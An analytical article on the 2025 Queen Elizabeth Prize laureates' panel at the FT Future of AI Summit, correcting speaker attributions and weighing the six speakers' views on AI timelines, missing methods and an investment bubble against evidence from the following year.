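# The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize laureates' panel at the FT Future of AI Summit

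## The prize, the six speakers and the record of what they said

In November 2025, six of the people who built modern artificial intelligence met in London and discussed its past and future for a little over half an hour. They were Yoshua Bengio, Bill Dally, Geoffrey Hinton, Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Madhumita Murgia, the AI editor of the Financial Times, interviewed them, and the newspaper presented the conversation at its Future of AI Summit. The six disagreed about when machines will match human intelligence and whether investors have put too much money into AI. They also disagree strongly about whether AI threatens humanity, though they hardly discussed that question on the panel.

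The six speakers appeared together as winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, a British award for engineering of global benefit. The prize was for "Modern Machine Learning", in which a computer picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The citation from QEPrize, the prize's foundation, credits the field's recent advances to algorithms, processing power and datasets, and above all to their combination. It honours Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and the physicist John Hopfield for championing artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. Huang and Dally won for the hardware, and Li for the data.

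According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, Lord Vallance, who chairs the foundation, announced the seven winners at the Science Museum in London on 4 February 2025, and they share £500,000. King Charles III presented the prize at St James's Palace on 5 November and handed Huang a letter, which Huang described as a speech on AI safety, according to Particle News. Hopfield, an emeritus professor at Princeton who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, was at the palace, according to Princeton University's *Nobel laureate John Hopfield and alumna Fei-Fei Li honored*. He did not take part in the panel.

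The Financial Times called all six panellists the "godfathers" of AI, and PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways* repeats the label. It usually refers only to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. GZERO Media notes that those three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Li is closer to being their student. She told the panel that she was in the first generation of machine learning graduate students and read the three men's papers during her studies.

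### The speakers and what they had at stake

Murgia began by asking each speaker to describe a turning point. In these stories, which took up a little under half of the conversation, they explained most of the technology they later argued about.

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, described a tiny neural network that he built around 1984 and trained to predict the next word in a sequence. He used backpropagation, which works backwards from each wrong prediction to calculate how much every connection in the network contributed to the error, then adjusts each connection slightly. He did not give the network the meanings of the words. To predict better, it had to learn features that captured some of each word's meaning and use them to predict the features of the next word. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, start out the same way, but with far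 more text and a much bigger network. "The basic principles were the same," Hinton said. He attributed the forty-year gap to researchers lacking computing power and data, and not realizing they needed more of both.

Hinton's small network needed no human to mark its answers because it predicted the next word, which was already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. In supervised learning, people first label every example, such as by attaching the word "cat" to a picture of a cat. LeCun recalled that, as a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group in the late 1980s, he argued with Hinton about this. LeCun then thought that supervised learning was the only kind anyone had properly worked out. Hinton told him that progress would have to come from learning without labels. By the mid-2000s, LeCun had come to agree.

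LeCun's best-known work is the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images. Smith (2025) reports in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that machines using his system for handwritten digits at one point processed 10 to 20 per cent of all cheques in the United States. On the day of the panel he held a chair at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook.

Around 2006 and 2007, Li was a young professor trying to get computers to recognise objects in everyday photographs. Every algorithm she could find kept failing on pictures it had not seen before. She and her student decided that the missing ingredient was data, since children take in an enormous amount of it in their early years and the machines of the time had very little. Over three years they built ImageNet, a set of 15 million images that people around the world sorted by hand into 22,000 categories.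 Supervised learning worked so well on it that researchers, LeCun included, put self-supervised learning aside, and by his account it took until about 2016 or 2017 to persuade people to return to it. In November 2025 Li was a professor at Stanford and a founder of World Labs, a start-up that works on what she calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. She told the panel that the best language models still failed simple spatial tests, a weakness her company hoped to address.

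Dally was chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes graphics processing units (GPUs), and Huang was its founder and chief executive. An ordinary processor (a CPU) works through a few streams of instructions very fast, while a GPU does many simple calculations at once. This suits drawing video-game images and, as it turned out, training neural networks. At Stanford in the late 1990s, Dally had been working on the "memory wall", the problem that fetching a number from memory takes a chip far more time and energy than doing arithmetic on it. He organised programs so that data flowed from one block of arithmetic to the next with few trips to memory, an idea that led towards GPU computing.

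In 2010 Dally had breakfast with Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague who was then using 16,000 CPUs at Google to train a neural network to find cats on the internet. Dally and a colleague at Nvidia repeated the experiment on 48 GPUs, in 2011 as he remembered it, and the result convinced him that Nvidia should build its chips for this kind of work. Huang recalled that laboratories in Toronto, New York and Stanford all approached the company at around the same time. He saw that a program that could split its work across one GPU could be made to run across many, and eventually across whole data centres, and said that after that "the rest of it is really engineering extrapolation."

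The two men had a stake in the bubble question. Windows Central's *China is going to win the AI race* described Nvidia that week as the world's most valuable company, recently worth more than $5 trillion, and Nvidia had reached that value by selling the chips that most AI runs on. In answering, the two were judging demand for their own company's products. They may still be right, and they know more about demand for GPUs than almost anyone, but a listener had reason to want figures from somebody else.

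Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, named two moments. One was reading Hinton's early papers as a graduate student and wondering whether a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. The other was the arrival of ChatGPT, after which he turned his research towards the dangers of AI. He told the panel that he was bringing together an international group of experts to track AI's capabilities and risks. He and Hinton spoke as academics, while each of the other four had ties to a company whose prospects depended partly on the answers to the panel's questions.

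### When the six sat down

Published accounts of the panel's date differ by a day. FT Live, the newspaper's events business, gives 6 November in its video description, which Video Highlight reproduces in *The Minds of Modern AI*. Liang and Hsiao's *Jensen Huang and AI pioneers debate whether field is in a bubble* gives 5 November.

Both dates would make sense if the six recorded the conversation on the 5th and the summit showed it on the 6th, and several details suggest this. QEPrize's *2025* (2025), the foundation's review of its year, describes the panel as "shared during the summit" on the day after the King's ceremony, but the separate interviews with Li and Bengio that day as "live". A photograph beside that passage is labelled "051125 AM". Murgia opened with "Good afternoon, good morning", which suits viewers watching at different hours better than an audience in a hall. She spoke of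 the laureates as sitting around a table, and Li remarked on the physics equations on the wall. Huang also spoke to the newspaper's reporters on the sidelines of the conference on the 5th, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025).

The panel was most likely recorded on the morning of 5 November, but the evidence is circumstantial. The label might refer to another event on a busy day that also included a round table at Downing Street, and neither FT Live nor the foundation says in these accounts that the panel was a recording. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrongly placed the panel at the prize ceremony itself.

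### Who said what

The date makes little difference to the arguments, but it matters who said what. Many readers know the conversation through a full transcript on The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts of talks. The speakers' names look correct for most of the transcript, and The Decoder's report agrees with it on who made the main remarks about LLMs. But the text shows signs of machine transcription. It has Hinton complaining that researchers could not solve everything "with that population", where he must have said "backpropagation". It gives his 1984 network forty training examples, although other accounts give a hundred, and the error may come from the "forty years" in Murgia's next line. It also puts part of one of Li's sentences under Murgia's name.

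These slips are small, but the transcript has more serious errors at the end, where Murgia asked everyone how many years it would take for machines to equal human intelligence. LeCun's answer appears under Bengio's name, Li's follows it without a break, and Bengio's appears under LeCun's name. Anyone relying on the transcript would nearly reverse the two men's views, concluding that Bengio thinks human-level AI needs a new paradigm and will take longer than people expect, and that LeCun thinks AI could do an employee's job in about five years.

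| What the speaker said | Name in the transcript | Actual speaker | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is "not going to be an event"; abilities will expand step by step | Bengio | LeCun | PYMNTS and Pace, from the FT's article |
| Five to ten years of progress towards a new paradigm; it will take longer than we think | Bengio | LeCun | Continues the same answer and fits his earlier remarks |
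| Parts of machine intelligence will surpass ours and parts will never resemble it | Bengio | Li | cnyes |
| Few people can recognise 22,000 objects or translate 100 languages; human intelligence keeps a critical place | None | Li | Pace; PYMNTS for the last remark |
| There is "no conceptual reason" why machines could not do nearly everything people can | LeCun | Bengio | Pace |
| On current trends AI reaches an employee's level, for one class of engineering tasks, in about five years | LeCun | Bengio | Continues the same answer |
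| The success of labelled ImageNet data drew researchers away from self-supervised learning | Murgia | LeCun | He is describing his own research |

The best outside evidence for these corrections is the newspaper's own article, as relayed by PYMNTS, an American business news site, and by Pace in *Artificial intelligence as human, experts* for the Italian daily Il Sole 24 Ore. Because both drew on the same article, they count as one source. A report on cnyes, a Taiwanese financial news site, adds the line about the parts of machine intelligence that will never match human intelligence, and attributes it to Li.

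The speaking order in the transcript also supports the corrected names. In the opening round, Murgia went from Bengio to Dally, Hinton, Huang, Li and finally LeCun. With the names corrected, the closing answers come in reverse order, from LeCun to Bengio, because Murgia had gone round the table one way and come back the other. Li never answers if the printed names are right, though Murgia had asked each of them to. The names of Huang, Hinton and Dally in the closing answers need no change. Together, the press reports and the seating make the corrected names about as secure as they can be without a speaker-by-speaker transcript from the FT.

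### LeCun's exit from Meta

Before LeCun answered the question about a bubble, Murgia pointed out that he worked at a company and so saw both the research and commercial sides of the field. LeCun replied that there was plenty of money to make from LLMs, and that the bubble was the belief that they would reach human-level intelligence. To the audience, Meta's chief AI scientist was casting doubt on the technology that Meta was spending billions on. His answer seemed to go against his own interest, which tends to make people trust a statement more.

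LeCun's position at Meta had been weakening for months. The company's Llama 4 model had disappointed. In June 2025, Smith reports, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, was moving the company away from the long-term research of the laboratory LeCun had led since 2013 and towards releasing products quickly. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division.

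On 11 November, less than a week after hosting the panel, the Financial Times broke the story in *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*. It reported that LeCun had told associates he would leave in the coming months, and that he was in early talks to raise money for his own company. The company would work on world models, systems that learn from video and spatial data how their surroundings behave. LeCun declined to comment at the time but confirmed the plan later that month, saying he would stay at Meta until the end of the year. The new company, AMI Labs, has since raised $1.03 billion.

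The panel's audience could not have known any of this, beyond the reshuffle at Meta that the press had already covered. It changes how LeCun's answer should be read. His remark seemed to go against his own interest, but it also made the case for the company he was preparing to start, because if LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, somebody has to build a system that can. From that November he had as much at stake in his answer as Huang had in his, but it would be unfair to suppose that he held the view because of the company. He had argued for years that LLMs would never reason and plan as people do, which had put him at odds with Zuckerberg, and he left Meta to act on that view. The Financial Times presented the new venture as a continuation of research he was already doing there.

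## When machines will match human intelligence

Near the end of the conversation, Murgia asked each of the six speakers how many years remained until a machine would match the intelligence of a human, or even of a clever animal such as an octopus. She wanted quick answers, but most of the speakers changed the question before answering.

LeCun, who spoke first, expected gradual change rather than a single event. He predicted significant progress in five to ten years towards a new paradigm, a basic method other than today's LLMs. He expected human-level machines some time after that, and later than people think. He was judging machines against the kind of intelligence seen in animals as well as people.

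Li compared machines with people one ability at a time. In her view, machines already surpass most adults at recognising objects and translating languages. But she thought other parts of their intelligence would never resemble ours because people build machines for different purposes, just as aeroplanes fly but not like birds. She gave no date for machines matching human intelligence, and her view implies that there may not be one.

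Huang said "we're already there", meaning that AI was already general enough to turn into a huge number of useful applications, and called the question academic. Hinton answered a narrower question, when a machine will always win a debate with you, and said this would "fairly definitely" happen within twenty years. Dally thought it was the wrong question because the aim is to augment people, not replace them. He doubted that AI would ever be creative, empathetic or good at dealing with people.

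Bengio disagreed. He saw no conceptual reason why machines could not eventually do nearly everything people do, although they lagged in robotics and spatial tasks. He said that if one trend continued, AI would reach an employee's level in one category of engineering work in about five years. He added that the future was very uncertain and that nobody should make big claims about it.

Most of these answers are compatible. An AI could be useful across the economy in 2025, as Huang held, yet lose some debates until 2040 and still have less dexterity than an octopus. Dally and Bengio do disagree, at least in what they expect, because Dally suspects that some human abilities will stay beyond AI's reach. An AI could do an engineer's desk work by 2030, as Bengio 's view allows, while LeCun's new paradigm is still being developed. Bengio's and LeCun's views conflict only if AI that can do engineering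 can also do AI research, and so find whatever LeCun thinks is missing. Bengio raised that possibility.

### The trend behind Bengio's five years

Bengio did not name his source, but his description matches the work of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon". METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people had needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of March 2025, it was about an hour, and the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

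A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from 1 hour to 167 takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings, which is about 52 months at seven months each. Starting from March 2025, the extrapolated trend reaches a month-long task around mid-2029. That is a little under four years after the panel, so Bengio's "about five years" was, if anything, slightly cautious.

The seven-month doubling time may also have been too long. When METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, the doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, but for models released since 2023 it was 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a work month after 2.6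 more doublings, in about September 2027.

The measurements behind this date are rough. In January METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In a note that March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by around 30 per cent, with a possible range of 0 to 60 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size shifts the September 2027 date by only about four months.

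In a statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so the models of 2023 and 2024 passed through this easier range, which explains some of their apparently fast progress. The effect is smaller for later progress, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length above half an hour.

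The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble a job. At the 50% horizon, models fail half of their attempts, a rate that employers would not accept for long from someone doing month-long assignments. The tasks also have answers that a program can check. The 2025 figure came from a different set of tasks, so 1 hour and 27 hours are not strictly comparable. METR also tried some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

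OpenAI's published figures from its own research work are much less flattering. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finish without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon closer to 3 hours than to 27. The table shows how much the choice of starting point and doubling time matters.

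| Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | Mid-2029 |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 131 days | November 2027 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | Mid-2028 |
| About 3 hours, on OpenAI's own research tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| About 3 hours, on OpenAI's own research tasks, November 2026 | 7 months | Spring 2030 |

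The last two rows assume that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does not. At 80 per cent success, Naam's projected frontier horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the figure from Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is reconstructed from another index, so those ratios are less reliable than they look, but the direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's 46 per cent. Bengio's five years seemed slow compared with METR's latest tests but looks reasonable given OpenAI's data.

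### AI that does AI research

Bengio told the panel that AI good enough at programming and research to help design its own successors could "change the game". A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project took this as a reason to shorten their timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company forced to choose would keep its AIs over the best team of human researchers.

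Outsiders can check very little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous anyway.

OpenAI's timetable is slightly slower. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 46 per cent figure, published two months later, shows that an agent may sometimes finish a task lasting days and still fail more than half of those lasting an afternoon. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is close to the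 kind of work at which METR found models weak.

### Can a machine always win a debate?

Hinton's test is the easiest of the six to try, and a large study had begun three weeks before the panel. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared these shifts with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

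The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

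The AI systems won largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and their accuracy hardly mattered.

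This is far from always winning. The AI and the debaters argued with separate members of the public, never with each other, and with an average lead of only a few points, the AI could still have lost often. Just over half of the initial opponents who talked to an AI were not won over. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

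*This House Debates AI* comes closer to what Hinton described. It tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people judging each one. The model won 51.2 per cent. Current models would presumably do better, but "always" is a very demanding standard, since one eccentric panel of judges could make a model lose. Twenty years now looks far too long if Hinton meant that AI would usually beat a good human debater, but it may not be enough if he meant "always" literally.

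### Dally's doubt about creativity

Dally assigned olympiad mathematics to machines and creativity to people, a division that is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of late 2026. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in early December by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

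Unlike an olympiad problem, which has a known solution that a clever teenager can find in a few hours, these two problems had no known solution, and many experts expected the wrong answer to the first. If a mathematician had solved either, nobody would hesitate to call the work creative. Dally could reply that mathematics is unusually suitable for training AI because proofs can be checked, and that creativity also includes deciding what is worth doing. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful gives that reply some support, but the reply is a smaller claim than the one Dally made.

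The evidence on empathy is less clear. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talked to either an AI or a professional fundraiser about giving to Save the Children, without knowing which. They rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and it raised over three times as much extra money. But these were ten-minute text conversations between strangers, and seeming empathetic in them is a small part of what Dally was talking about.

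### What LLMs may be missing

The panelists disagreed most deeply about method. LeCun said that the field was still "missing something big", and that no robot was nearly as smart as a cat. Li gave the example of simple spatial tests that language models still failed. Bengio had already objected to the name "language models", because the systems start out that way but developers then train them as agents that take a series of steps and interact with people and computers.

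Bengio's point makes LeCun's claim harder to test. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and developers reward it for success. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could fairly say that predicting the next word had not been enough, even if Bengio could reply that development had started with it. Their main disagreement is over whether anything learned this way will carry over to the physical world.

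LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Suppose that a system watches a video of a car passing a tree and must predict the next second. A model that predicts pixels has to guess where every leaf will be, which is impossible and also useless. JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene:

1. Training software hides part of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a list of numbers, called a representation.
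2. A second encoder turns the hidden part into a representation of its own.
3. A third network, the predictor, guesses the second representation from the first.
4. The software measures the distance between the guess and the real representation, and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink it. Details that nobody could predict, such as the leaves, tend to drop out of the representations.

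The system could predict perfectly without learning anything about the scenes if both encoders turned every scene into the same numbers. In the video versions, designers prevent this by making the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first, rather than training it directly on the prediction error.

A robot can then use the predictor to plan. It considers many possible sequences of movements, predicts the representation each would lead to and picks the one whose result is closest to the representation of its goal. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, tried this in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot footage. In two laboratories that were new to the model, robot arms picked up objects and put them down elsewhere in about 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot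 data, though still well short of what a cat can do. LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs, in the hope of taking the approach much further.

Measurements supported Li's complaint. In *Thinking in Space* (2024), Yang and colleagues, including Li, tested AI models with over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces, such as how far apart two objects were or which way to turn. People averaged 79 per cent, about 33 points above the best model. In 2025, METR extended its time horizons to other fields. It found similar horizons in mathematics, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the results are better evidence for what Li told the panel than for what systems can do in December 2026.

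A week after the panel, Li's company, World Labs, released Marble, which turns text, photographs or video into a three-dimensional scene that users can explore and edit. Convincing scenes are useful for designing games and training robots, but they do not yet show that the system can predict what would happen if someone pulled a tablecloth off a table. The proofs of late 2026 are strong evidence that systems descended from LLMs can reason, but a machine that can settle a question about four-dimensional spheres may still be unable to find its way around a kitchen.

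### Huang's later announcements

Huang has continued to declare that AGI has arrived, in March 2026 and again in September. In March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. His September declaration was a post on X about GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model. Duprey (2026) notes in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* that Huang was responding to news that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had not confirmed that the model was AGI, according to KPRC AM 950's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (2026).

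Huang's September claim is much easier to defend than the one he made to Murgia, because GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than anything available in November 2025. But if AGI already existed when the panel met, it could not also have arrived with a new model ten months later. His reasons changed each time, from useful applications to popular agents to one model trained on his company's hardware, and none of them is a test that an AI could fail.

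## Whether AI investment is a bubble

Murgia put the question to Huang first, asking whether people were getting ahead of themselves and heading for a crash like the one that ended the dot-com boom. An AI bubble exists if investment in AI exceeds what its future earnings can justify. That can happen even if the technology succeeds. The internet became as important as its enthusiasts in 1999 expected, but many people who bought internet shares that year still lost most of their money.

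### Dark fibre and AI factories

Huang began with the dot-com years, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Most of it stayed "dark", meaning it carried no signals. He said almost every GPU you can find today is "lit up and used".

Huang expected this to last because models that reason before they answer do much more computation per answer than early chatbots did, and people are using them more and more. He called these trends "two exponentials", and their effects multiply. If each answer takes five times as much computation and people ask for four times as many answers, total computation rises twentyfold.

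An AI system also has to generate each answer when somebody asks, because the answer depends on the question and its context, whereas a computer can store an article or a film and send out copies for almost nothing. Huang therefore compared data centres to factories that produce tokens, the words and word pieces that make up a model's output. He thought the world needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of these factories to serve industries worth trillions, because AI does work itself, while older software only gave people tools. Most people did not use AI yet, so he thought construction had only begun.

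The fibre comparison is a good reply to the claim that the chips are sitting idle. But GPUs would be just as busy if customers were paying less than the computing cost and investors were covering the difference.

Full use also doesn't show how long the chips will stay useful. Suppose a GPU costs $44,000 to buy and install. Five years of constant use is about 44,000 hours, so the owner has to earn $1 an hour, on top of electricity and upkeep, to recover that cost. If better chips make the GPU worthless after two and a half years, the owner has to earn $2 an hour, even with constant use. Fibre can stay useful for longer, since a cable that nobody needed in 2001 could still carry traffic years later.

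Huang has since responded to the concern that AI chips have short useful lives. In May 2026 he told an interviewer that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine", according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*. If so, the pessimists overestimated how quickly old chips lose their value. But old chips are expensive because new ones are scarce, and the scarcity would end if investors stopped paying for so much computing.

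In the same interview, Huang quantified the two exponentials. He said that agents need about 1,000 times as much computation as the earlier systems, and that 100 times as many people want to use AI. Together those would make a 100,000-fold increase in roughly two years, which is hard to believe. ChatGPT alone had about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and a hundred times that is more than the world's population. Huang may have meant agents only. He is surely right that both are growing, but his figures are too unreliable for planning a data centre.

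### Cheaper answers and total spending

Dally argued that models were becoming better and cheaper to run, and that people had barely started to find uses for them. He guessed that demand had reached about 1 per cent of its eventual level.

Dally's example of falling costs was attention, the part of an LLM that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. For every earlier token, each layer of the model stores a "key", which helps it judge whether the token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. He mentioned two improvements on the standard method. In grouped-query attention, several parts of the model share keys and values, while multi-head latent attention compresses them. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its 2024 model DeepSeek-V2. That model has 128 attention "heads" working in parallel, and each head's basic key or value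 is 128 numbers long. The table compares the three methods for a model of that size.

| Method | What each layer stores per token | Numbers stored | Memory for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | A key and a value for every head (2 × 128 × 128) | 32,768 | 393 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, eight groups | A key and a value for every group of 16 heads (2 × 8 × 128) | 2,048 | 25 GB |
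| Multi-head latent attention | A compressed list of 512 numbers that stands in for all the keys and values, plus 64 for the token's position | 576 | 7 GB |

The last column assumes the model's 60 layers and two bytes per number. The main saving is in the data that the chip has to store and move. Dally spoke of "far less computation", but each head still has to compare the new token with all the earlier ones. He had worked on data movement at Stanford, and reducing it lets one GPU handle many more conversations at once, which makes each answer cheaper.

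Cheaper answers mean more money for Nvidia only if use more than doubles every time the price halves, so Dally's argument depends on that growth. Suppose customers buy a million answers at $1 each and the price then halves. If they now buy 1.5 million, their spending falls to $750,000. If they buy two million, it stays at $1 million.

So far, buyers seem to have spent more on AI computing power even as it became somewhat cheaper. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew more slowly, 2.1-fold in the year after the panel. The comparison is rough because Nvidia does not sell all the chips.

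The 1 per cent figure is harder to defend. Nvidia's sales were running at about $228 billion a year when Dally spoke. A hundred times that is nearly $23 trillion, or roughly three quarters of the annual output of the United States. If demand does grow a hundredfold, most of it will have to come at far lower prices, and Dally gave no reason to think revenue would grow as much.

He had a better argument about what happens if something else replaces LLMs. GPUs can run many kinds of program, so they should keep their value better than chips built for one kind of model. That protects Nvidia if AI methods change, but not if its customers run out of money.

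### What the others meant by a bubble

Dally and Huang, both of Nvidia, denied most firmly that there was a bubble. Dally said he did not think there was "any bubble here". Huang was slightly less direct. When Murgia suggested that he was saying no, he replied that the world was "well in the beginning of the build out of intelligence", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

Li accepted that markets have their own dynamics and sometimes correct themselves. She was more interested in the long run, noting that AI is less than seventy years old, or about seventy-five counting from Alan Turing, while physics is more than four hundred. She said new abilities such as spatial intelligence would open up new applications. This is a good reason to expect more discoveries, but investment in a young field can crash even if the field has a great future.

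Bengio also agreed with Huang about the long run. But he warned that past progress in AI did not guarantee further progress, and that there would be "financial consequences" if it fell short of expectations. Hinton did not answer the question.

LeCun saw a bubble in the belief that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, but not in applications or infrastructure. He thought the investment was justified because once people had smart wearable devices helping them through the day, serving them all would take an enormous amount of computing.

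That distinction works less well for the financing than for the technology. Suppose a company borrows to build data centres because it expects to sell human-level AI, but ends up with a very good coding assistant. The data centres will still be useful, as LeCun says, but the company may be unable to repay its lenders. If investors have put in more than assistants and wearables can earn back, LeCun's bubble of belief is also a financial one. Bengio's warning covers this case, but LeCun doesn't address it.

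### The year after the panel

Demand for GPUs stayed strong over the twelve months after the panel, and bets against it did badly. Nvidia (2025) reported two weeks after the panel that its cloud GPUs were "sold out". A year later, Nvidia reported that its revenue had doubled, and its growth had sped up.

| Nvidia's results | Quarter to 26 October 2025 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion |
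| Growth on a year earlier | 62% | 103% |
| Data-centre revenue | $51.2 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Net income | $31.9 billion | $65.3 billion |

"Hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. By subtraction, sales to hyperscale customers grew by about 70 per cent.

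The companies that sell AI also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd writes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering ever. That shows how much investors were willing to pay for the shares, but they might pay as much in a bubble.

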